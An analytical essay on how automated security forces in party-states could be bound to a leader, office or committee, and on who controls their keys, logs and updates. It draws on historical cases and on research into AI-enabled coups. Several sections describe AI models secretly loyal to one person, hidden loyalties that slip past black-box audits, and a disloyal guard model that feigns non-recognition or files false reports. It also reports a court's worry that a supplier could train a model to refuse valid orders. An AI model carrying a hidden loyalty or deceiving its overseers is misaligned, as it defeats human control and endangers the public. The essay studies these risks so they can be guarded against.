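No public source shows whether Xinjiang's party secretary, or anyone in Beijing, can search the IJOP directly, or whether the platform holds records on officials of that rank. The evidence on top leaders' access to surveillance concerns older, cruder tools, mainly wiretaps and paper files.

### A leader who can search everyone

If the surveillance system took orders only from a named leader, only he could open the files on his colleagues. He would see rivals forming alliances before they were ready to act, but they could not see him forming his own. Something close to this existed in Chongqing under Bo Xilai, the city's party secretary from 2007 to 2012, who also sat on the national Politburo and hoped for a higher post.

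*Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (Ansfield and Johnson, 2012) reports that local officials in Chongqing listened to a call made to Hu Jintao, then China's leader, in August 2011. Ma Wen, the minister of supervision, was visiting the city and called him on a high-security line from the state guesthouse. Special devices detected the eavesdropping. One analyst said that Bo Xilai, the city's party chief, had tried to tap nearly every senior leader who came to Chongqing because he wanted to know what they thought of him.

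The equipment had come from a state-financed programme against crime and unrest, which Bo's police chief, Wang Lijun, had designed. Bo could therefore spy on leaders with a system built for spying on gangsters.

Nearly a dozen people with party ties confirmed the wiretapping to Ansfield and Johnson, all anonymously and at a time when Bo's enemies had good reason to talk. The party's public account of his fall did not mention it. A court in Chengdu gave the story some support in September 2012, when it sentenced Wang to fifteen years in prison, partly for using surveillance measures on many people without approval or with forged approval papers. The court did not say that any of them were national leaders. A year later another court jailed Bo for life for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power, but he was not charged with tapping his superiors.

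The forged papers matter for any design that relies on a superior's approval. Wang ran the police force that was supposed to follow the procedure, so the paperwork didn't restrain him. A digital signature would be harder to forge, but it would help only if the approval had to come from somebody outside his control.

Ansfield and Johnson report that Bo discovered Wang had been tapping him and his wife. When Beijing's investigators closed in, Bo tried to blame Wang. By then Wang had filed two complaints with the party's discipline commission accusing Bo of ordering taps on central leaders, but the commission rejected both at the time. Software bound to a named leader would have blocked Wang's searches, provided that nobody on Wang's side maintained it.

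Mao had a similar grievance. In November 1965 he removed Yang Shangkun, who would help run martial law in 1989, as head of the party's General Office, and the party accused Yang of secretly bugging him. Yang's office had recorded Mao's conversations, officially to give the party an accurate record, and Mao had learned that his words were in an archive he did not control. The party cleared Yang after Mao's death.

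Rivals also adapt to being watched. Ansfield and Johnson write that China's leaders trusted telephones so little that they often gave important information only in person or on paper. Cameras at every gate would reveal those meetings too, but not what people said at them.

The leader's exclusive access creates a new danger when he dies. If only his key can decrypt the files, they may become unreadable, which would relieve most of the committee. But the secretary in the compound has the leader's token, and in an hour he could copy files that he could use for the rest of his career. If the system automatically alerts the leader to his rivals' movements, it would also keep sending those alerts to his device after his death.

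### Files that pass to the next chairman

If the surveillance system obeys whoever holds the office, a new chairman inherits the files on the people who appointed him. They know this when they choose, so they might prefer a candidate who owes them a great deal or one they have damaging information about. They could also demand that the files be destroyed before the vote, but they would have to trust whoever claimed to have destroyed them.

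The best-known security chief to keep a file on his leader is Erich Mielke, who ran East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, from 1957 to 1989. Heidemeyer's *The Ministry for State Security and Its Relationship to the SED* explains that the Stasi's statutes made the decisions of the ruling party's Central Committee and Politburo the basis of its work. Mielke nevertheless kept a red suitcase containing papers from the 1937 Nazi trial of Erich Honecker, who led the party from 1971 and whose years in a Nazi prison were central to his reputation. The file included a prison official's recommendation to release Honecker, saying that he sincerely wished to prove his change of heart at the front. According to The Independent, the party would have regarded keeping such a file on its leader as high treason.

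NZ Herald, repeating the German paper Bild am Sonntag, reports that Mielke had the 25-page dossier compiled in 1971 and threatened to reveal it at a Politburo meeting in October 1989, and that Honecker resigned almost immediately afterwards.

The archive that holds the Stasi's records gives a more cautious account in Stasi-Mediathek's *Ehemalige Büroräume Erich Mielkes nach der Auflösung des MfS*. In this version, on 17 October the prime minister, Willi Stoph, called on Honecker to resign. In the discussion that followed, Mielke reportedly warned Honecker that if he didn't resign, Mielke would tell what he knew, and some people would be surprised. Honecker told him to go ahead. Mielke muttered something, and nobody pursued it because nobody understood the threat. It remains unresolved whether he meant the suitcase.

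The archive's version makes it seem unlikely that the file brought Honecker down. His colleagues had organised against him, crowds were in the streets, and Mielke had already chosen his side. The day before the meeting, Mielke had sent Egon Krenz, the challenger, a report on the public's growing hostility to the party, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz mit Information*. This ordinary report may have mattered more than the file. A security chief can influence a succession by choosing which colleague receives an accurate account of the public mood.

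Krenz, who succeeded Honecker, said in 1990 that the Stasi had been a state within the state that also controlled members of the party. He had an interest in saying so, because he had been the party secretary responsible for security. But Mielke's suitcase shows at least that formal party control didn't stop the minister from keeping private material on the party's leader.

Mielke's successor, Wolfgang Schwanitz, inherited the office without these files. On 1 December 1989 he told the parliament that he had taken over only two empty safes from Mielke. Around that time, investigators searched Mielke's old rooms and secured documents, including the suitcase. No list of what Mielke had kept there survives.

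If the archive had been digital and access had been tied to the office, Schwanitz would have been able to open it as soon as the registry listed him, but he would have found only what was still in it. A chief who expects dismissal can copy the files he wants and delete the rest. A designer could require several people to approve every deletion. Preventing copying is harder because a chief can photograph his screen.

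### Searching one another

If a committee controls the system, it must decide whether its members may search one another. One option is to forbid it. Soviet censors who opened international mail had instructions to leave alone anything addressed to party and government leaders or members of the Central Committee. Former KGB officers have also said that, after Stalin, the party forbade the service to collect compromising material on senior party officials. The evidence for this ban is mostly their recollections.

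The ban would have suited men who remembered Beria, and it is consistent with party control of the KGB. FAS's *Party Control* describes the Politburo and a department of the Central Committee's staff as supervising the KGB, though it formally belonged to the government. In Time's *The KGB*, the defector Vladimir Kuzichkin insists that the KGB did everything on the Central Committee's orders. Neither account establishes which leader could order it to watch another. The protection also ended when a person lost rank. Boris Yeltsin, who had fallen out with the leadership and left the party, wrote in his memoirs that after the 1991 coup, transcripts of his conversations turned up in the safe of Gorbachev's chief of staff.

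An automated system would make such an exemption easy to get round. Software could refuse every search for the premier's name, but a rival could still look up the premier's driver, doctor or number plate. Extending the exemption to everyone around him would help, but it would create a growing group of people whom no investigator could examine, and plotters could avoid surveillance by meeting in their homes.

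China's party charter instead sends the decision upwards. Under the version in force since 2017, a discipline commission that suspects a member of the party committee at its own level can make a preliminary check, but it must report to that committee and to the commission above before opening a case. If the suspect sits on the party committee's standing committee, the higher commission does the checking and asks its own party committee for approval. There is no higher commission for the seven men at the top, and the charter doesn't spell out who could investigate them.

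In practice, the Politburo Standing Committee has decided such cases itself. According to the official account, it heard a report in December 2013 on Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, who had retired from the Standing Committee in 2012. It ordered further checks and decided the following July to open a case. When the party announced the investigation of Zhang Youxia this January, it attributed the decision to the Central Committee, using a phrase that can also mean the few people who act in its name, or in effect Xi.

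These rules govern the opening of a case, but much of the searching happens before that. For example, someone had to collect the material that the Standing Committee discussed in 2013. China's 2018 Supervision Law lets anti-corruption investigators use technical surveillance after "strict" approval and has another agency carry it out, but it does not specify who gives that approval. It is not publicly known how the system treats a preliminary search of a serving Standing Committee member.

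Suppose the compound's seven-member committee must approve each search of a member's records. Asking all seven members for approval would warn the target. If only the other six are asked and four approvals are enough, a faction of four can investigate its opponents at will, while the minority can never search anyone. Requiring five of the six protects the minority better, but then two friends of the target can block the search, so three real conspirators could shield one another indefinitely.

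### Who reads the log

Nobody can see a search happen, so the only protection afterwards is a log of who opened whose file, when and for what stated reason. An administrator could delete an embarrassing entry, so the software should calculate a hash for each entry, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the text, and include it in the next entry. If someone deletes an entry, the hash in the following entry will no longer match the one before it. An administrator with full control could recalculate all the later hashes, so each committee member would need to receive the newest hash every hour and keep a copy for comparison.

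Random checks of the entries can also miss abuse. Suppose operators make 10,000 searches a day and an auditor reads a random one per cent. If an operator looks up a colleague ten times, the auditor has only a 9.6 per cent chance of seeing any of those searches. Software that flags every search for a committee member solves this for direct searches, but it misses searches for the member's driver. It also can't show who asked the technician to run a search.

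The log of searches is valuable because it shows what each member is curious about. If only the leader can read it, he learns whom his colleagues suspect, while his own searches stay hidden from them. If every member sees each entry at once, nobody can search the others secretly, but an investigator following a real plot would alert the plotters with his first search. Delaying access by thirty days would protect the investigation, but a succession could be over long before then.

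A designer might tie the delay in disclosing entries to the renewals the leader signs to show he is alive. Entries would stay sealed while he kept signing and become visible to the whole committee once a renewal was overdue. With hourly renewals, the premier would learn before dawn that the vice-chairman had asked where the premier was. The committee would also see whom the dead leader had been investigating. Members who found their own names would have a reason to join forces before choosing his successor, and to look closely at any candidate who had helped with the searches.

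## Who can change the binding, and can rivals trust it?

The committee's seven keys, its threshold of four and its sealed log are all stored in software, so whoever holds root authority can rewrite them. Suppose only the leader may edit the compound's list of approvers. He could replace four colleagues' public keys with those of his secretary, his chief bodyguard and two nephews. He could then collect four valid approvals from the new key holders, and the drones would verify each signature correctly. The four colleagues would still have their tokens and might not find out until they tried to use them.

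If the leader can edit the list of approvers, the committee's approval doesn't constrain him. Plotters will either get the order approved or change who approves it, whichever takes fewer people, so requiring four approvals protects nobody if one person can edit the list. Binding the force to an office has the same weakness. The keeper of the registry of officeholders can decide who commands the force on the night a leader dies, but a holder of root authority can make the machines consult a different registry.

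### Where root authority can sit

A leader who holds root authority alone is as safe as the design can make him, but if nobody can use his root key after he dies, the other six can never replace him on the list, remove a traitor or install a signed repair. They can still command the force, but after three more deaths or arrests, nobody can. The device with the root key is also more useful to a thief than the token the leader uses to give orders, because a thief with the token can send orders only until the leader's renewals lapse, whereas a thief with the root key can enrol himself.

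Few leaders would write or install the software themselves, so the power to change whose orders it accepts would tend to fall to the ministry engineers who sign its updates. Their minister would matter in any succession, and his colleagues would have reason to fear him, as Beria's colleagues feared his control of the interior ministry. The engineers could also act without the minister. While a disloyal colonel can bring over one regiment, an engineer who can sign an update could change the list of people whose orders are accepted in every drone in the capital within minutes.

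The ruling body could also hold root authority itself at a higher threshold, for example four of seven approvals for an order and six for any change to the list. A bare majority could then use the machines against the other three members but could not remove them from the list. When the leader died, the six survivors would all have to agree on who took his seat, so each would have a veto. If a second seat fell vacant before they agreed, the remaining five could never reach six and could not change the list. Technicians would then have to reload every machine by hand, which would give them the root authority that the design was meant to keep from them.

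A reserve rule could let two thirds of the Central Committee fill seats whenever the smaller body cannot. That would settle in advance the question that Khrushchev and his opponents fought over in 1957. The threshold for changes also has to apply to changing the threshold itself. If changes require six votes but four members can lower that requirement to four, then four members are enough to make any change.

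The internet already depends on a shared key of this kind. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the master key used to authenticate the naming system in two guarded buildings in the United States. Each building has seven volunteer key-holders from around the world, and the staff normally need at least three of them to use the key. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of the volunteers from travelling, several agreed to send their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watch by video while the staff used the master key. Nobody is known to have misused the keys, but the arrangement gave the staff in the building some of the control that the volunteers normally held.

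### When the supplier sets the limits

Suppliers can hold root authority too, if they keep the ability to send updates. Even suppliers that can't send updates decide during training what a system will and won't do. In February 2026 this led the Pentagon to clash publicly with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argues that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. In March the Pentagon announced that it deemed the company and its products "a supply chain risk, effective immediately", Fortune (2026) reports.

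Anthropic later told a federal appeals court that it had no way to see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The court was more concerned with what the company could build into them, and on 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorized. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motive didn't matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that in August another federal court had struck down a parallel designation made under a law that requires an adversary. The dissenting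 judge warned that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk if it enforces limits the government dislikes.

The company was still considering a further challenge in late September. The two sides disagreed in public, before judges who could rule against either of them. A party-state has no such court, so a supplier's limits would probably last only until the leadership noticed them and objected. But the Pentagon's worry applies to any state that buys its systems, because the supplier may have trained them to refuse valid orders.

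### Why a ruler might want a council that can depose him

A committee with root authority could remove the leader himself from the list, so it isn't obvious why he would agree to one. Myerson (2008) offers a reason in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. In his model, leaders fight over an island that yields a steady income. A leader needs captains to win the battle, so he promises each of them a share of the income afterwards. Once he has won, challengers appear only occasionally, and he can rule without his captains between battles, so he is tempted to keep their money. The captains foresee this and won't fight for him unless he would lose something by cheating them.

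How much a leader risks by cheating a captain depends on what the captains can do together. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, and when he cheats one, the others don't find out. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains talk to one another, and if the leader cheats one, they all refuse to fight for him next time. In a strong court, they can bring him down at once.

In Myerson's example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each side has 30 captains, who need 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total. With future income discounted at 5 per cent a year, ruling the island is worth 100 to a leader who keeps paying his captains. If he stops paying and keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger defeats him, it is worth 90 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 360. A leader with only a weak court would therefore cheat, and the captains, knowing this,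 would never have joined him. With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing because he falls immediately, so he pays and the captains can believe his promise. An absolute leader in this example cannot recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, while a leader with a strong court can still recruit when his rivals have 38.

An automated guard would increase a leader's temptation to cheat his colleagues. If it deters challengers, a leader who cheats keeps the proceeds for longer, and colleagues who can only refuse to help him next time have less power over him. Myerson finds that a weak court can support only a small force when challenges are rare. To restrain a ruler who has loyal drones, his colleagues would need the power to remove him, so the machines must accept their decision to take him off the list. On this reading, a committee with root authority is a strong court,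 while one that only approves orders is at best a weak one. If the leader can secretly edit the list, his colleagues may not learn that he has cheated one of them.

The model also suggests when a ruler would accept such a committee. A leader gains from limiting his own power before the battle, but in peacetime he would rather pay about 23 captains than 30. A new leader who is still counting votes three weeks after his predecessor's death might agree to a committee that can remove him, because he needs its members to believe him. A leader with ten years in office and a new fleet of drones would have much less reason to agree. Designers who want collective root authority would probably have to build it in early in a leader's rule.

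If supporters hold power as a council and insist on equal shares, they keep the group small because every newcomer dilutes what the others receive. In Myerson's example, such an oligarchy settles at 18 members instead of 30, which makes it weaker against outside rivals. A committee that controlled its own list might likewise be slow to fill empty seats, even though each vacancy would make the next change harder to approve.

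### How power-sharing breaks down

Myerson's captains can punish a leader who cheats them, but real allies often can't. Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictatorships have no independent authority to enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies and their armed agents, and that violence is always available to settle a dispute. The allies can deter the dictator from taking more power only by threatening to replace him. Because they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, they may let a small power grab pass. After several of these, he may be too strong to remove. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and his examples include Stalin, who began as first among equals. Svolik expects this outcome to be rare but to occur in every kind of dictatorship.

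A leader can take over root authority gradually, through changes too small to provoke a rebellion. When an elderly committee member retires, he can give that member's key to a loyalist. A year later, he can cite a security breach and move the signing of updates to an office he controls.

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009), a working paper, models the balance of power behind such bargains. A ruler needs some minimum share of the country's total power to stay in office, and if he has less, he must recruit allies to make up the difference. To see what an automated guard could do, suppose that the minimum is half and that he controls 30 per cent, so he needs allies with another 20 per cent. If he then replaces soldiers who follow his allies with machines that answer only to him, and this moves 25 per cent of the total power to his side, he has 55 per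 cent and no longer needs allies.

Boix and Svolik predict that rulers drop councils and legislatures when power shifts in the rulers' favour in this way. Their data on dictatorships fit the prediction, though they had to use rough proxies for the balance of power, such as how far a country depends on a few exports. Nobody has measured the effect of who controls the palace guard.

Boix and Svolik also disagree with Myerson about what makes the allies' threat believable. In Myerson's model, supporters turn on a leader together because each expects the others to do so, and the court creates that shared expectation. Boix and Svolik think the stakes are too high for expectations to decide the matter, and that a rebellion depends on how much power each side has and on what the allies gain by supporting the dictator. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader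 only when they give other elites access to the state, which makes those elites possible challengers. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) add that sharing spoils counts as sharing power only if there is some way to enforce the deal.

If these critics are right, a seat on the approving committee is worth little to a member who cannot hurt the leader in some other way. But control of root authority is itself a share of power. Six members who can remove the leader from the list can take away his machines, so they have some of the force that Boix and Svolik consider essential. Members who can only approve orders lack that force, though they have the shared expectation.

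### Does software make the promise firmer?

Software could help against small, gradual breaches. Svolik argues that formal bodies such as a politburo reassure the ruler's allies partly because everyone can see when the ruler breaks the rules on membership or voting. Software can notify every approver each time the list changes, and it can also hold a change for fourteen days. If a leader replaced four colleagues' keys, those colleagues would then have two weeks to call the garrison commander. But the delay would also leave a dead leader's seat empty for two weeks, unless the designer added an exception, which plotters would then try to use.

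Engineers can go further and put the rule into hardware. Many phones contain fuses that the manufacturer burns once to record its own key, and the chip then starts only software signed with the matching private key. A drone with the seven members' keys burned in would accept no new approver until someone replaced the chip. That makes the promise very firm, but it also prevents legitimate changes, such as replacing committee members who retire or die. The fuses could instead record the key of an office that certifies new members, but that office would then hold root authority.

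However, software also lets a ruler break the bargain quickly. To win over a regiment of human guards, he had to promote, transfer and dismiss officers over several years, and his allies could watch. With the root key, he could change the allegiance of every machine in an evening. He could also keep his promise about the first fleet and buy a second one that obeys only him. The first fleet's software cannot prevent that purchase, so his allies would have to notice it in a budget or a delivery.

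Software probably strengthens a bargain that the allies could already defend, because it warns them early of a breach. It does little for allies who couldn't act on the warning.

### Can members check what they were promised?

Members can check ordinary code with some effort. The code that counts signatures in a drone can be short enough for each member's own technicians to read. Each team can then compile the same source code on its own computers and compare hashes with the others. If the engineers have made the build reproducible, every team gets an identical file. The teams should also list the keys stored in the drone, since an extra key would give somebody secret access.

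A committee member who asks for technicians to inspect the leader's drones signals that he expects a betrayal, and the leader may treat the request as evidence of a plot. Inspections would therefore have to be routine and cover every machine, under a rule the committee adopted before anyone had a particular reason to ask.

A drone that recognises faces and judges threats also contains an AI model, and inspection reveals much less about the model than about ordinary code. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read like code. Rival teams could in principle repeat the training, but it can be expensive, and small differences between computers usually stop the results from matching exactly.

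### Loyalties that no list records

Davidson and colleagues distinguish singular loyalty, which is open, from secret loyalty. Rivals can see a singular loyalty coming and object, withhold money or prepare to leave. A secret loyalty leaves the official binding in place, so the machines could count four signatures correctly for years and then favour one man when the succession is decided. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI project is most likely to plant such a loyalty, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also do it. They distinguish it from a simple backdoor, which makes a system misbehave in a few cases chosen beforehand, because a secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests even in situations he had not foreseen.

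In April 2025 they judged that secretly planting such a loyalty in a prominent AI system would be very difficult, because it took a great deal of technical work. They worried about a later stage, when AI systems do most of the work of building new ones. An executive could then have one generation of systems make the next secretly loyal, with few people watching. Other AI systems might detect the first attempt, but once disloyal systems were doing the development, they would help make later systems disloyal too.

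Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that detection methods may also improve, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside audits of small models rarely uncovered a hidden loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom it served.

A designer can limit the damage by keeping the signature check outside the model's control. If the gate's motor runs only after a simple, separate device has counted four signatures, a disloyal model can't close the gate by itself. It can still pretend not to recognise an intruder, or falsely report that the premier's car looks suspicious. The more judgement a state leaves to its machines, the more a model with a hidden loyalty can do without breaking the binding.

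### Which checks could survive in a party-state

Davidson and colleagues, who write mainly for democracies, concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their remedies on his way to seizing power, but argue that he can't remove some of them alone, such as government oversight or terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means. That argument is weak in a party-state, where the leader heads the body that does the overseeing and the suppliers depend on it. The checks most likely to last there are those that also protect the leader.

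Fingerprints of trained models are one such check. A fingerprint is a hash of all the numbers in a model, and if each committee member keeps a copy of it from the day of inspection, the members can later confirm that the machines still run the same model. This costs almost nothing, and it protects the leader from his own technicians. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the model hasn't changed, so it can't expose a model that was already disloyal when it was inspected. Every legitimate update also produces a new fingerprint, so the members could end up approving one each month on the word of the office that wrote the update. A tampered drone could report the expected fingerprint unless a separate chip did the measuring.

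Separated duties would probably survive too. Under this arrangement, different organisations write, test and sign each update. Party-states have long divided armed power in a similar way, and the Soviet plotters of 1953 could turn to the army because Beria did not control it. The arrangement restrains everyone except the leader they all report to. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to have security that holds even against their senior executives. The equivalent in a party-state would have to hold against the general secretary, and it is hard to see who would enforce it while he was in power. After his death, separated duties could become a real check, because each organisation might favour a different heir and any of them could hold up an update.

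Buying from several suppliers has a less certain effect. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance, independent of the others, of having hidden a loyalty in its machines. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is disloyal is 10 per cent. With three equal suppliers, it falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least a third of the force is disloyal rises to 27 per cent. Small forces have carried out coups when the plotters could keep others from intervening, so a disloyal third might be enough. In a party-state the chances would not be independent, since one security ministry could press all three firms to hide the same loyalty.

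The off-switch that Davidson and colleagues recommend protects against disloyal models as well as disloyal people if engineers wire it into the hardware so that no software can override it. A leader who distrusted his suppliers would want one, but he would probably refuse to share it, because sharing it would give his colleagues much of the power of Myerson's strong court. If only he can use the switch, it doesn't protect his rivals while he lives, and whoever reaches it first after his death will control it.

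## Would systems that obey the law, or many separate commanders, do better?

Binding machines to a leader, an office or a ruling body determines who may give an order, but takes no account of what the order would do. A drone that needs four members' signatures will seal the compound once it has them, whether the members want to keep out a mob or trap the premier. Human officers sometimes did consider what an order would do, as General Xu did in 1989 when he refused to lead his troops into Beijing. Two proposals are meant to restore part of that check. One is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the leader. The other is to divide the machines among many human commanders, so that a leader can use the whole force only with their help.

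### Refusing an order from the right person

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its master into trouble. A human official who breaks the law for his boss can go to prison, and a soldier has a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, but an AI henchman faces no punishment of its own. In a party-state, the leader also has little to fear from the courts, so a henchman working for him would have almost no reason to obey the law.

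*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces it to the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law for his employer is still accountable for it. The new part is the view of O'Keefe and colleagues that AI systems can already read and apply laws as people wrote them, with some reliability. Earlier writers mostly expected programmers to translate a few rules into code. In the compound, the software would check the vice-chairman's order against the rules on confining a committee member and estimate whether a court would find it unlawful. It might consult a human lawyer in a hard case and refuse in a clear one. The order would still need a valid signature, so lawfulness would be a second test in addition to the binding.

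Davidson and colleagues recommend the same rule for military AI, and want many independent teams to test it in a very wide range of scenarios before any army deploys it. They also suggest that AI systems should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. The alerts could matter more than the refusal. If the drones only reject the vice-chairman's order, he can try something else, but if they also tell the other committee members, he loses the advantage of surprise. However, someone has to choose who receives the alerts, and a leader would probably choose only himself.

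### A ban on firing at home

More speculatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest a hard rule that fully autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. An army could use these weapons abroad, but at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. Human soldiers alone would have to deal with a rebellion at home.

Beijing in 1989 shows how far this rule can differ from obedience to the law. China's constitution allowed the State Council to impose martial law on parts of Beijing. Premier Li Peng signed the order on 20 May, and the city government's first decree under it let soldiers use any means to stop the activities it banned. A machine that checked only whether the order was lawful might well have fired on the protesters, while one that could not fire on citizens would have left the leadership dependent on human troops.

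The ban would still let a ruler use machines in many ways during a succession, such as operating gates and cameras, which involves no shooting. A ruler could also exploit the ban's exceptions. An official who can classify a crowd as foreign agents can lift the ban, and China's leaders partly blamed the 1989 protests on hostile forces abroad. Because the rule lets machines fight other machines at home, two contenders could use drones against each other's drones above the capital. The ban also depends on a drone correctly detecting which country it is in, and an attacker can fake the satellite signals it navigates by.

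Beijing has another reason to reject a strict version of the ban. It regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and the people there as Chinese, so the ban would cover a war over Taiwan, which its army has spent decades preparing for.

### Law that permits almost anything

A system that obeys the law restrains a leader only as far as the law does. When the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose, *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, explained how little that phrase excludes. Few American statutes limit which weapons the military may use, and courts have rarely ruled on such questions. A president could declare an insurrection and argue from *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 Supreme Court case, that no court may review his finding. OpenAI then accepted terms that barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation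 or department policy required human control. The lawyer thinks the clause achieves nothing, because hardly any rule requires human control. The paper is commentary by an open sceptic of the department, who often thinks the legal arguments are wrong but expects officials to use them.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president. In that case, a robot that obeyed the law would be bound to the office of president.

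Other gaps exist because legislators wrote the laws with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a human takes them but harmful when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. Anyone may legally notice a politician walking into a colleague's house. A system that observes every such visit in the capital for a year can map each faction, perhaps without breaking any law.

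### Facts the machine cannot check

Software designed to obey the law may not know the facts that determine whether an order is lawful. Suppose the vice-chairman orders the drones to detain the premier for poisoning the leader. The arrest may be lawful if the premier did it, but the drones have no way to find out. In August 1991, Yanayev claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to serve. Even software that understood the Soviet constitution perfectly would have needed a doctor to examine Gorbachev in Crimea to test that claim.

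O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacist withholds a prisoner's medicine. A law-following pharmacist that trusted the note would withhold it. To detect the forgery, it would have to telephone the doctor, and an automated guard would similarly need independent witnesses whom a plotter had not reached first.

Soldiers have long struggled with such judgements. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the view that no abstract calculation can settle how much military advantage justifies harm to civilians. States often hold that the conduct that makes a civilian a lawful target cannot be defined. Too much caution also leads to deaths, because a weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can leave its own side's soldiers exposed. An automated palace guard that waited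 for proof of an intruder's intentions would protect the palace poorly, so its designer would probably let it act on suspicion. A plotter could then trigger it by creating that suspicion.

### When the authorities disagree

In Russia's 1993 crisis, obeying the law would have meant defying the man who won. On 21 September President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament by decree, although the constitution gave him no such power. The Constitutional Court ruled against him that night, and the parliament swore in Vice-President Alexander Rutskoi as president. Both men claimed to command the army. On 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building and Rutskoi surrendered. Machines that followed the court would have obeyed Rutskoi. In December the authorities announced that voters had approved a new constitution, which strengthened the presidency. From then on, law-following machines would have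 obeyed Yeltsin.

Davidson warned Filan that designing the machines to do nothing until such a dispute is over can hand victory to a minority. If a tenth of a force is secretly loyal to a plotter and the other nine tenths default to inaction in any constitutional crisis, the plotter can win with that tenth alone.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that machines could enforce the law too well. The United States began with an illegal revolt, and he wondered whether automated forces would prevent every such break with the law, including healthy ones. Davidson conceded that even a careful attempt to build in today's law might lock in too much. But he replied that nobody can avoid the choice, because an automated army will favor some side in a crisis even if no one meant to decide which. At present, he said, power struggles settle such crises more or less at random. He hoped that machines could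 instead weigh the interests at stake and choose wisely, but the outcome would then depend on what their designers consider wise.

### Who decides what the law means

Davidson and colleagues discuss three ways to handle a law that is unclear. The AI could follow what whoever wrote the rule intended, but this gives the writers too much power, because they may have intentions that nobody else can find in the text. It could judge for itself what the text reasonably means, but then it might act on a loophole nobody foresaw. Or a committee could interpret the rules, as courts do, and designers could train the AI to predict the committee's judgements and act on them.

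They warn that full deference would let the committee stage a coup. Human soldiers would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed to govern the country, but machines trained to defer to the court would enforce the claim. They therefore prefer an AI that predicts what the committee would say if all its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith. Davidson gave Filan an American example, in which the machines act on how the Supreme Court's judges would rule if they were trying to be reasonable. When Filan said good faith was hard to define, Davidson answered that AI can work with vague ideas as people do, without a mathematical definition.

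If the machines follow the committee's actual rulings, a corrupt committee controls them. The good-faith version avoids this by having them follow an idealised committee, but then the real members may be unable to correct a mistake, because the machines may treat the correction as a sign of bad faith. Power then passes to the people who supplied the training examples of reasonable judgement.

The way the software interprets the law can also determine who wins. In the compound, the vice-chairman had the Politburo appoint him, and the premier had the Central Committee appoint him at a meeting that the Politburo had not convened. Software that read the charter literally would reject both appointments. Software that followed the charter's purpose would probably accept the premier's, since the body entitled to choose had chosen him. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI should read laws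 literally or by their purpose, and add that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they like.

Davidson and colleagues' surest recommendation is to put enormous effort into finding difficult cases before deployment, including absurd ones, and to keep the principles that fail catastrophically least often. A succession with two rival meetings would belong on any list of such cases. In a party-state, a team that included it would have to describe the leader's death to officials who might not want to read about it.

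### Lawfulness where the party stands above the courts

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to other moral rules partly because elected legislatures enact it and partly because there are settled ways to resolve disputes about it. Neither reason applies well in a party-state. In China the legislature's standing committee interprets the constitution, and the party controls the legislature. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, the head of the supreme court, told judges to resist Western ideas such as judicial independence. An AI trained to predict how these institutions would rule would largely learn to predict the party leadership. Under a strong leader that would mean predicting him, and after his death the AI would have nobody to predict.

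The leadership can also change the law when it gets in the way. In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the presidency's two-term limit. An automated guard designed to enforce that limit by refusing a third-term president's orders would have accepted them from that day.

Chinese law gives some people grounds to object. Under the Police Law, an officer may refuse an instruction that goes beyond the legal duties of the police, as long as he reports it to a higher authority. The legislature's standing committee can annul unconstitutional orders of the State Council, and in May 1989 dozens of its members signed a call for an emergency session on the crisis, but the session never took place. A machine waiting for the committee's decision before it enforced martial law would have waited indefinitely, so its designer would have needed to specify whether it should treat the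 lack of a decision as approval.

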